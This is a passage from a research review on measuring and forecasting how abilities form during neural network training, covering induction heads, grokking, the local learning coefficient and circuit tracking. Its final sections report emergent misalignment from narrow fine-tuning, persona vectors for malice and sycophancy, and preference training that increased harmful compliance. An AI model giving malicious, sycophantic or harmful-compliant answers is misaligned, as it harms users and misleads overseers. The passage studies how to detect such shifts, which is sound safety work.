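The team also changed the model design so that each head could match against the previous token as well as the current one, which removed the need for a previous-token head in a separate layer. One-layer models could then learn to use earlier text in this way, and deeper models learned it sooner. The result suggests that the first step of the circuit delays the second, as a forecast based on the precursor requires.

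Other work finds the same order. In the small language models described in *stagewise development in neural networks*, a LessWrong post, previous-token heads start to form in one stage of training and the induction circuit is complete in the next. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) suggests that neither the previous-token head nor the induction head lowers the loss much without the other. The previous-token head may still form first because knowing the previous token also helps with other predictions, such as how a common phrase continues. If so, the head could form in a model that never learns to copy.

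### Predicting the time from the training settings

The simplest way to predict when induction heads will form uses no internal measurement. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (the number of passages per update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per passage). They fitted this formula for the number of updates before induction heads begin to form:

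U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the batch size and C is the context size. Model size made no significant difference. The table applies the formula to four settings.

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,820 | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

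With larger batches and longer passages, the model needs fewer updates but more text. For models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. The settings ranged so widely, from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update, that the correlation could be this high despite sizeable errors in individual cases.

The last row matches the settings of Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints. Howe tested five of them, with 70 to 410 million parameters. None could copy after 1.07 billion tokens, but all could by the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. The formula's prediction of 820 million tokens is somewhat early, even considering that it predicts the start of the change. But all five models learned to copy between the same two checkpoints, which supports the finding that model size matters little.

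Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all. They trained 60 models on artificial text and varied two properties. The first, which they call frequency, is how often a token recurs. The second, reliability, is the probability that it is followed by the same token as before. The boundary between success and failure lay near

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

Reliability has to be about 0.37 when frequency is 0.1, and about 0.2 when frequency is 0.5. Outside this boundary, the ability does not form, so a formula for when it forms does not apply.

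The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of settings, using three random seeds for each, and found little variation between seeds. For more specific skills, the variation can be large. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. On a test of repeating a pattern of digits, some of the smaller models never succeeded, and those that did learned at different times, even when they were the same size. Researchers have to look at the individual run to predict such differences.

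### Forecasts for individual runs

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language in which the current token sets the probabilities for the next one. Parts of the text repeated at varying distances, so the networks could not succeed by always copying from the same distance back. Howe counted the copying ability as having appeared when copying lowered the loss by at least 2 at two evaluations in a row. A reduction of 2 multiplies the probability of the right token by about 7.

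The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Howe compared it with an alarm based on training loss, using the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight.

| Alarm | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the alarms and the events came in the same order across runs. It does not depend on how early the alarms are, so a signal that only detects the event as it happens can still have a high correlation. In at least one run, the loss alarm came 25 steps after the event. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake.

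The copying ability also rose slightly before its sudden jump, but the timing of this early rise was unrelated to that of the jump (correlation −0.03). In these networks, an internal measurement signalled the jump in advance, which neither the loss nor early behaviour could do.

Howe used 15 runs to measure how much the time from the alarm to the event varied, and from this derived a rule that predicts the event 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The interval was meant to contain 90% of events. When Howe tested the rule on the other 15 runs, the event fell inside the interval in all of them.

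The events in all 30 runs came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps, so someone who knew only the settings could have made a fair guess. The 300-step interval is about a sixth as wide, a real gain in precision, although the differences between runs were modest.

Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs with different settings. In the first blind test, the networks were wider and the text repeated less often. All ten events fell inside their intervals, with a median lead of 1,012 steps. The second test used what Howe calls an entirely different language, though it was the same kind of language with a new table of probabilities. Nine of ten events fell inside their intervals, with a median lead of 988 steps. Neither test produced a false alarm in its three blocked runs.

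### Runs that cannot learn to copy

The alarm never went off in the original experiment's 15 blocked runs. Ten used text without repetition, which gives a network nothing to copy, and five used one-layer networks, which cannot form the circuit. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the ten runs without repetition and cause false alarms, but its score stayed between 0.036 and 0.061. In the experiment's language, the current token contains everything useful for predicting the next one, so attending to the previous token does not help unless the text repeats.

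In real language, however, earlier words often help to predict the next. Howe therefore built a second language in which the next token also depended on one bit of information about the token before the current one. In ten blocked runs, the previous-token head now formed because it helped with this prediction, and the alarm went off in all ten. The alarm had looked reliable in the first set of blocked runs only because the precursor had no other use there.

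Howe repaired the rule by requiring that the previous-token score pass its threshold and the network show the slight early rise in copying at the same evaluation. In the second language, the early rise alone gave false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined rule gave none in the ten blocked runs of either language. In ten runs that did learn to copy, it put the events in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

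Howe chose the combined rule before seeing these results, so it was not fitted to the failures it corrected. A likely explanation for its success is that the early rise in copying shows the network has begun to use the previous-token head for copying as well as for its other purpose. This would also explain why early behaviour can be useful in the combined rule even though its timing alone predicted nothing in the first language.

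Across the copying experiments, the appropriate rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. At 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Showing that the rate was below 5% would take at least 59 such runs without a false alarm.

### From a fixed lead to a ratio

The fixed lead of about 975 steps held in two blind tests but failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size, 2.35 times. A gap of about 2,200 steps is far outside the interval of 825 to 1,125. The earlier tests had succeeded because their changes hardly affected how long the networks took to learn to copy.

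Howe then divided the step of the alarm by the step of the event. Across 80 runs, which covered both languages and a threefold range of event times, the median ratio was 84.3% and the range was 73.9% to 89.8%. In the median run, the event therefore came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm.

Howe had found the ratio in finished runs, so it needed to be tested on new ones. The new rule predicted that the event would occur between 1.11 and 1.36 times the training step at which the alarm went off. In five runs with a new learning rate, the event always fell within this range, at ratios between 1.16 and 1.23.

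The ratio rule is much less precise, but it still works when the settings change and nobody knows the typical event time. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts the event between about steps 6,100 and 7,500. That interval is nearly as wide as the range of event times in the original 30 runs, so within a single set of settings the rule adds little to knowing the typical time. The five ratios in the blind test were close together, which suggests that a narrower interval might be possible.

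Nobody has explained why the ratio is near 1.19. Howe suggests that different things a network could learn compete for influence over its weights, which would stretch the whole process in proportion, but has not tested this.

### Larger models and other abilities

In larger models, there is good evidence that the precursor appears before the ability, but not that it can predict when the ability will appear. Howe found that previous-token heads appeared before copying in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo, another public model family. After 1 billion tokens, for example, an OLMo-2 model had these heads but could not copy.

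Howe says that public models cannot test forecasts for individual runs because each setting has only one run. Baherwani and colleagues had ten runs of each Pythia size, but the checkpoints are too far apart. Copying appears between two consecutive checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. If the ratio of 1.19 held there, there would be at most about 160 steps of warning in a run of 143,000.

It may also be harder to know which heads to watch. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters and found induction heads within the first 2% of training. Only about a third of the heads that were in the circuit either when it first formed or at the end of training were in it at both times. A monitor that followed only the final model's induction heads would therefore miss many of the early ones. For the public models, Howe used the highest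 previous-token score among the early layers' heads, which avoids choosing a head in advance.

The forecasts cover one ability, in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. Developers of the largest models usually have a single run to observe, so they have no similar runs for calibrating a forecast interval and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. Howe argues that they could create blocked runs by removing the data that teach a particular ability, and considers a collection of such runs the most useful thing to carry over to larger models.

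The method also works only if researchers know which internal structure has to form before the ability appears. Howe knew which head to measure because researchers had worked out the induction circuit years earlier. For most abilities that worry safety researchers, nobody has identified such a structure.

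## Measures that need no known algorithm

Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss only after working out the network's algorithm, and they said that larger models would need progress measures that do not depend on the task. Researchers have since tried several, based on the shape of the loss around the current weights, the weight matrices, the network's internal vectors or its gradients.

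### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss much. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Suppose V(ε) is the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at that minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. The table gives examples with two weights, x and y.

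| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Volume left when ε is 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| x² + y⁴ | 3/4 | 1/1,000 |
| x² | 1/2 | 1/100 |

An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has an LLC of d/2. In the last row, y has no effect on the loss, so the network in effect has only one weight. Mathematicians call such a minimum degenerate, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy. The last two rows have the same curvature at the minimum, because x² + y⁴ has zero curvature in the y direction there. Measures of flatness that use only curvature therefore give both the same value.

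Nobody can calculate V directly for a real network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling:

1. Start from a checkpoint and take many small training steps with random noise added.
2. Add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, so that they explore only its neighbourhood.
3. Average the loss over the points visited, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by nβ, where n is the number of training examples and a larger β means less noise.

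In a bowl with d dimensions, the noise raises the average loss by about d/(2nβ), so the estimate is d/2, which is the correct value. Directions in which the loss is flat add nothing to the estimate.

Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) depend on the sampler's settings. For a network trained on addition mod 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used 500 samples from two separate chains, after searching a five-by-five grid of settings. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls measuring the LLC "extremely non-trivial". The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one.

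### Stages in a language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They smoothed the curve and divided training into stages at its plateaus. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure during each stage.

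| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved with more context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Other random seeds gave similar stages. This is good evidence that the LLC responds to real changes, since its calculation uses no information about attention heads or word sequences. But language models learn continually early in training, so almost any stretch of that period would probably contain some change. A comparison with randomly placed stage boundaries would show how much better than chance the plateaus are at locating changes.

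The LLC curve also doesn't show what the changes are. Hoogland and colleagues recognized the induction circuit because Olsson and colleagues had already described it. Using a test specific to that circuit, they found that the heads that would later form it began to work together during the second stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

The LLC can fall while a model builds a useful circuit or while it becomes more fragile, and the curve alone does not show which. In the language model, the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as previous-token heads formed. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Its LLC fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

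Later work applies the measure to one part of a network at a time. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated it for individual attention heads in a two-layer model. This let them follow the heads as they took on different roles, and they found a previously unidentified circuit for multi-token patterns. A general measure can therefore help researchers decide where to look for a mechanism, though they still have to work out what the mechanism does.

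### The coefficient and grokking

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) applied the LLC to modular addition in networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. They derived an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical solution with K neurons and modulus p, provided the network is not too wide. The network has d = 3pK weights, so this is only slightly below the d/2 of an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum. It is lower because each neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's answers, for example by doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four.

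The LLC falls much further if a solution needs fewer distinct neurons. With p = 113, the formula gives an LLC of 16,900 for 100 distinct neurons and 8,450 for 50. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. In their experiments, LLC estimates made from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalization.

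The theory explains why the general solution should be preferred. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, Bayesian statistics favours the one with the lower LLC, by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. But in grokking the number of examples stays fixed while training continues, so Cullen and colleagues treat the timing as a separate question about how training moves between solutions. Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory also leaves the timing unexplained.

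Other researchers use curvature. In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu found that the weights moved mostly along a single line during grokking. Curvature at right angles to this line rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. Raising the curvature artificially did not speed up grokking, but suppressing movement at right angles to the line prevented it. Curvature may therefore be a useful signal of grokking without being enough to cause it.

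### Counting directions in the weights

Measures based only on weight matrices take much less computation. They are often called spectral because they use a matrix's singular values or eigenvalues. *ILDR* (2026) argues that such measures usually give little warning because they reflect the network's representations only indirectly. It says the weight norm also gives little warning because it usually falls at or after generalization, although in the mainline model the norm fell thousands of epochs earlier.

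Effective rank gave almost no warning of grokking in the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained on addition mod 97. As a more direct count, they also kept only the strongest directions of one weight matrix, left the rest of the network unchanged, and found the smallest number of directions that kept the outputs within 10% of the originals. The table shows the range of this number across four matrices, averaged over the 29 networks that grokked.

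| Time | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| 3,000 steps before 95% test accuracy | 27–53 |
| At 95% test accuracy | 11–17 |
| 3,000 steps after | 9–14 |

For three of the matrices, the count reached the halfway point of its fall between 740 and 960 steps before the network reached 95% test accuracy. Test accuracy was already about 60% at that halfway point. Restricted loss, which relies on the known algorithm, reached its own halfway point about 1,000 steps earlier in the same runs.

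Counting the directions a network needs can mislead if the count relies on accuracy. In a simpler network without attention, Mehendale and Chopra found that the number of directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 after generalization, while the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed at about 122 out of 128. The gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one had more than quadrupled, so the network could lose more directions before any answer changed. The apparent simplification came from using a pass-or-fail measure, a problem also raised in the debate about emergent abilities.

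*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* uses a different spectral measure to detect when a network loses its ability to generalize. It shuffles the entries of each weight matrix and calculates the eigenvalues of the result. Theory predicts the range of these eigenvalues if the entries are random. Eigenvalues far above this range appeared as test accuracy fell back to chance, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Four other measures, including the weight norm, tracked the original grokking but did not detect the collapse.

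### Separating representation from readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* splits a network at its last layer. The layers before it form an encoder, which turns each input into a vector, or representation, and the last layer is the readout, which turns that vector into logits. A network can fail on new inputs because its representations are poor or because its readout uses them badly, and the paper measures these two problems separately.

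Its main measure of the representations is the critical dimension:

1. Group the inputs by their correct answer. For addition mod 113, this gives 113 clouds of vectors.
2. Project all the vectors onto a randomly chosen subspace with N dimensions.
3. Check whether flat boundaries can still separate the clouds.
4. Repeat with different subspaces, and find the smallest N for which the separation succeeds at least half the time.

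A low critical dimension means that the groups stay well separated even when most of the information is discarded. To check the readout, the team fits a new one to the same vectors and compares its accuracy with that of the network's original readout, much as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did with their refitted output layer.

The team trained networks on modular addition, permutations of five objects and sparse parity. Depending on the task and network, roughly 20–80% of the total fall in critical dimension on training data, and 5–50% on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise. The representations were therefore improving before test accuracy rose, but only slightly at the low end of these ranges. These percentages also include the memorization phase, so they overstate how much of the fall happened during the plateau.

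Meanwhile, the readout favoured the training data. The team measured how well the similarity of two inputs' internal vectors matched whether the inputs had the same answer, and found a much closer match on training data than on test data. The difference peaked around when the network finished memorizing and disappeared as it generalized. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

The split is most informative when it distinguishes two kinds of delay. Liu and colleagues had induced grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training examples. The critical dimension rose before generalization and the refitted readout became less accurate, so the representations were getting worse. With standard training, neither problem occurred and there was no delay. On modular addition, the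 representations improved during the delay, so similar accuracy curves can have different causes.

The measures also differed between architectures. During training on the same tasks, the centres of the clouds became more aligned in simpler networks and less aligned in transformers. This suggests that the two kinds of network solve the tasks differently, but it does not show what algorithm either one uses.

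### A kernel that matched the waves

The empirical neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one example would change the output for another. To compute it for a pair of examples, one multiplies the output's sensitivity to each weight on the first example by its sensitivity to the same weight on the second, then adds up the products over all the weights. The results for every pair form a square matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every example, so one can compare it with a wave over the inputs.

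Jennifer Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculated the empirical neural tangent kernel for a network with 512 hidden neurons that had learned addition mod 29. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues formed two blocks of 56. There are 14 possible frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so a full set has 28 waves and each block is the size of two sets.

The first block matched the waves in a and in b, and the second matched the waves in a + b and in a − b. The second block's overlap with the waves in a + b was 26.53 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.80 for random directions. In a transformer that used only two key frequencies, the top five eigenvectors from several layers matched the waves at those frequencies almost as well.

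This close match is less useful as a progress measure than it looks. The first block already overlapped with the waves in a and b before training because of how the kernel is built, so that overlap is little evidence of learning. The second block's overlap with the waves in a + b grew during training, but it grew fastest around the time grokking began. Calculating the overlap also requires the list of waves, so only the division into blocks could have been seen without knowing the algorithm.

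Lin also tested Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. On children's stories, the kernel's eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than a standard analysis of the model's internal activity did. Lin conjectured that the kernel might provide a new way to find features in trained models.

In November 2026, Lin announced in *Progress Report* that using the kernel to find features in other tasks was now a lower priority, despite its near-perfect match on modular arithmetic, the best-understood task in the field. Lin had wanted to know whether two effects seen in modular arithmetic would appear more widely: a gap opens in the spectrum once a network has learned its features, and the eigenvectors rotate to match those features. To find out, Lin tried to explain the original result with mean-field theory, which replaces many interacting parts with their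 average effect.

### Generality and meaning

The table compares these measures with restricted loss on the five properties of a progress measure. Only the figures for restricted loss and for the number of directions come from the same runs.

| Property | Restricted loss | LLC | Directions needed | Critical dimension | Kernel overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Smooth | Smooth after averaging | Smooth | Smooth | Smooth |
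| Lead | Halfway 1,966 steps early | Tracks the onset | Halfway 740–960 steps early for most matrices | 5–50% of the fall is early on test data | Fastest near the onset |
| Causal link | Finished network needs the waves | Not established | Imposing low rank did not help | Not established | Not established |
| Explanatory content | Which waves produce the answer | How degenerate the solution is | How compact it is | How well separated the answers are | Which waves, if already known |
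| Availability | Needs the final key frequencies | Needs training data and careful sampling | Needs inputs but no answers | Needs inputs and answers | Needs gradients and the waves |

The only clear advantage of the general measures over restricted loss is that they can be used when an ability's algorithm is unknown, but that is a large advantage. Their limitation is that they show that something is changing without showing what. Hoogland and colleagues make the same point about the LLC, which can detect a change without a known mechanism but leaves researchers to interpret it. They also expect only large changes to show up as separate stages, so a small but important circuit could form unnoticed.

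Some measures are less general than they look. Gu and colleagues propose the average distance between the embedding vectors of neighbouring numbers, such as 7 and 8. It is easy to calculate, and they report that it follows test loss almost exactly, so it gives little warning of changes in test loss. But using it assumes that a network that has generalized places neighbours close together. If the circles for the mainline model's five key frequencies are equal in size, neighbours are about a sixth farther apart than a typical pair of numbers. In such a network, the measure would fall mostly because the whole embedding was shrinking.

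Researchers can use toy tasks to calibrate general measures whose meaning is unclear. On modular addition, they know which structure forms and roughly when, so they can check what a general measure responds to. For example, Mehendale and Chopra counted the directions their transformers' embedding matrix needed to keep 99% of test accuracy, and found 7.7. The known algorithm makes this number interpretable. The embeddings concentrated on about four frequencies, each of which needs a sine and a cosine, so the expected count is about eight.

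A measure calibrated on one network may not work on another, even on the same task. The count fell sharply in transformers as they generalized, but not in any of the simpler networks that Mehendale and Chopra trained. Toy tasks are more reliable for ruling measures out than for confirming them. Using only a few small runs that never grokked, Mehendale and Chopra showed that the concentration of weights on single frequencies gives false alarms. Such false alarms would be very hard to recognize in a large model.

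## Watching language models from the inside during training

Nobody has described a large language model as completely as Nanda and colleagues described the mainline model. Their paper gives three ways progress measures might still work for larger models. Better tools might let researchers recover the full mechanism behind an ability, as they did for modular addition. Understanding only part of a mechanism might be enough to build a measure. Or researchers might find measures that work even though nobody understands what they measure.

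In language models, copying repeated text comes closest to the case where the full mechanism is known, because researchers understood the induction circuit well enough for Howe to base forecasts on one of its heads. The local learning coefficient is near the other extreme, since it detects a change without showing what changed. Most work on language models lies in between, where researchers know some of the components or directions that matter for a behaviour but not the whole computation.

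A measure based on partial knowledge has to track something that keeps the same meaning across checkpoints. For modular addition, it can track waves. The wave of frequency 14 is the same function of the inputs at epoch 2,000 as at epoch 40,000, so any change in its strength reflects a change in the network. Language models have no ready-made set of fixed functions like these, so researchers have to track parts of the model itself, which may change their roles during training.

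### Circuits that change late in training

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a public model with 1.2 billion parameters. Their clearest result concerns a task called indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom met, and Anna handed a book to", the model should continue with "Tom". The model has 272 components, made up of 256 attention heads and one block of neurons in each of its 16 layers. At each checkpoint, the search for a circuit went as follows:

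1. Pair each of 500 prompts with an altered version that has a different answer, for example by swapping the names.
2. For each component, estimate how much the right answer's probability would change if the component behaved as it does on the altered prompt.
3. Keep the components with the highest scores for each prompt, either the top 10% or the top 30%.
4. Define the task's circuit as the components that make this list for at least 95% of the prompts.
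5. Set the circuit's output to zero and measure accuracy. Then do the same with a random set of other components of the same number and type.

Li and Subramani calculate a circuit's necessity by subtracting the model's accuracy without the circuit from its accuracy without the random set, then dividing by its normal accuracy. If a model normally gets every answer right, but gets 80% right without the random set and 30% right without the circuit, the necessity is 50%.

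With the top 30% of components, necessity for this task was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens until the main stage of training ended at about 4 trillion. OLMo-2-1B then had a short final phase of training on curated text with a falling learning rate. The team examined two versions of this phase, each about 51 billion tokens long, or 1.3% of the length of the main stage. After this phase, necessity was 9–13%.

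The team searched for a new circuit at every checkpoint, so an outdated circuit alone does not explain the drop. Even the circuit found after the final phase mattered little more than a random set of components. The model may have begun to use different components for different prompts. In the stricter lists of the top 10%, the share of a prompt's components that nearly all other prompts also used fell from 19–26% to 7%. The comparison with random components is also unreliable in such a small model, where removing just a handful greatly reduces accuracy. Either way, researchers who based a measure on a circuit from the main stage could not assume that the circuit still described the model after the final phase.

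The same phase produced jumps in accuracy on other tasks, from 2% to 37% on two-digit addition and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice test about the colours of objects. A progress measure should anticipate such jumps, but testing whether a circuit is necessary could not have done so, because removing a circuit can't lower the accuracy of a model that is already at chance. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating excluded loss on pairs that the network already got right from memory. There may be no such examples for an ability that a language model lacks. A graded score, such as the probability of the right answer, would make a change easier to detect.

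Li and Subramani also studied five finished models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of individual neurons. The table gives results for the top 10% of each.

| | Heads and neuron blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that at least half the prompts use (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

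Larger units such as attention heads recur from prompt to prompt, but removing the circuit for one task damages other tasks about as much. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, only three attention heads belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and one of them directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. A measure based on such components could rise while almost any ability was forming, so false alarms would be likely. Individual neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of them are used in most examples of it. The mainline model had neither problem, because it used the same five frequencies for every sum and removing any other frequency did no harm.

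The result also depends on how researchers look for the circuit. Li and Subramani used two search methods and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The circuit that researchers track for a task may therefore reflect the search method as much as the task.

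### Features that change after accuracy levels off

Many researchers follow features instead of components. A feature is a direction in a model's internal space that responds to one recognizable thing, such as plural nouns. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long list. But separate lists for two checkpoints are hard to match up, because a feature's direction may have changed between them.

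A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single list of features for several checkpoints and gives each feature its own direction at each checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from models including Pythia. It estimated how strongly each feature affected the model's answers to grammar questions at each checkpoint, which shows when a feature starts or stops affecting those answers.

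Between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, Pythia's features became more abstract. Early features often responded to particular tokens, and many of these faded, along with features that researchers could not interpret. Later features responded to whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs ("arrival" from "arrive"), and grew stronger. The change continued after accuracy had levelled off.

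In grokking, the model's internals change before its test accuracy rises. Here, some of the internal change comes after accuracy has reached its final level, so it can't be used to predict a rise. It could still affect how the model handles unusual sentences, though accuracy on ordinary sentences wouldn't show this.

The crosscoders reproduce the model's internal vectors only approximately. When the team ran the model on the reconstructed vectors, its loss usually rose by less than 0.2, meaning the typical probability of the right token fell by up to 18%. For checkpoints far apart in training, the loss rose by about 0.35, which is a 30% fall in that probability, and more of the listed features went unused. The method therefore works least well over the long intervals where the largest changes happen. Like restricted loss, it is also retrospective, because a crosscoder needs the later checkpoint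 to relate earlier features to later ones.

### A model with concepts built in

The company Guide Labs chooses features before training rather than searching for them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. To train it, the team built a library of over 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents and used an automatic annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text with those concepts.

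Just before the model produces its logits, a layer splits its internal vector into labelled concepts and a remainder. Each logit is the sum of the contributions from these parts. If one concept adds 3 to a token's logit, another adds 1 and the remainder adds 0.5, the logit is exactly 4.5. In an ordinary model, researchers have to estimate such contributions after training.

Madsen and colleagues measure how accurately the model predicts the concepts in a text, how cleanly it separates known concepts from the rest, how much of each prediction passes through the concepts, and how well its internal concept vectors match the human labels. All four measures improved as training compute increased over a thousandfold range. They used small models to predict Steerling-8B's validation loss to within 0.11, equivalent to an error of about 12% in the typical probability of the right token. They also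 predicted three of the four concept measures closely.

Measures like these are available at any point in a run. But they are smooth partly because they average over thousands of concepts. A single concept could become important abruptly without much effect on the average, just as total loss can fall smoothly while separate skills improve in jumps. The forecasts also concern how a finished model depends on its training budget, not when something will change within a run.

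Choosing the concepts in advance creates a different blind spot. No list can cover everything in a text, so the remainder holds what the list leaves out, and a behaviour that nobody thought to label could develop there. If the remainder's share of a prediction grew, that might be a warning, but it would not show what the behaviour was.

The concept layer accounts for only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the model's average benchmark score is still within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Developers who want to monitor training this way have to decide before the run starts.

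### Following a trait through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, further training that adapts a language model to a particular purpose, can change the model's character as well as its skills. In 2025, researchers reported that models fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, sometimes began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. This gives safety researchers a practical reason to look for changes inside the model, because a developer who tests only for the narrow fault would miss the broader misalignment.

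Later that year Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. They track a trait as follows:

1. Ask the model the same questions under two opposite instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it.
2. Average the internal vectors for answers that show the trait and for answers that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.
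3. Run a fixed set of prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and measure how far its average internal vector has moved in the direction of the persona vector.

Suppose the internal vectors had only two numbers, and their averages were (5, 2) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. The difference is (4, 0), so the persona vector would point along the first number. If fine-tuning moved the model's average from (1, 2) to (3, 6), the shift along the trait would be 2, and the change of 4 in the second number would not count.

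Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on many datasets. The shift along a trait's persona vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed that trait in its answers. For mismatched pairs, such as the shift towards malice and the amount of sycophancy, the correlation was 0.34 to 0.86. The vectors are therefore partly specific to their traits, but also reflect a general decline in behaviour.

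These correlations compare models after fine-tuning, so they show that the internal shift and the behaviour go together, but not which comes first. Before training, the team also measured how much further the training answers lay along a persona vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts. Datasets with a larger gap tended to produce models with more of the trait, so this measurement gave one kind of advance warning.

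A team at OpenAI led by Miles Wang found a related signal in GPT-4o by training a sparse autoencoder and comparing features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which the team called a toxic persona feature, normally responds to text by morally questionable characters and became much more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. Ablations provide the same kind of causal evidence for the mainline model.

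The OpenAI team also varied the share of wrong answers in the fine-tuning data. In some cases the feature was already more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, although the behavioural test found no misalignment at that level. This is the closest of these results to an early signal. But each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the result does not show that the feature would rise before misaligned behaviour appeared within a single training run.

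A more sensitive behavioural test might also have narrowed the gap. If a model gives a malicious answer once in 1,000 questions, a test with 50 questions will probably find nothing, even though an internal average may already have shifted. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave GPT-3 models more arithmetic questions. An internal measure can still be useful if it takes less compute than asking thousands of questions, but that is different from detecting a change before the model's behaviour has changed at all.

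### Predicting side effects from the data

The interpretability company Goodfire has extended this approach to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *How Goodfire used Ai2’s open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, 2026), from the research institute behind OLMo, describes how Goodfire predicted, before a full training run, which behaviours the training data would strengthen or suppress. Goodfire then compared its predictions with Ai2's official checkpoints.

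Preference training had made the model more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual examples in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not. The researchers then changed some of the data and tested whether this reduced harmful compliance while keeping the gains in capability.

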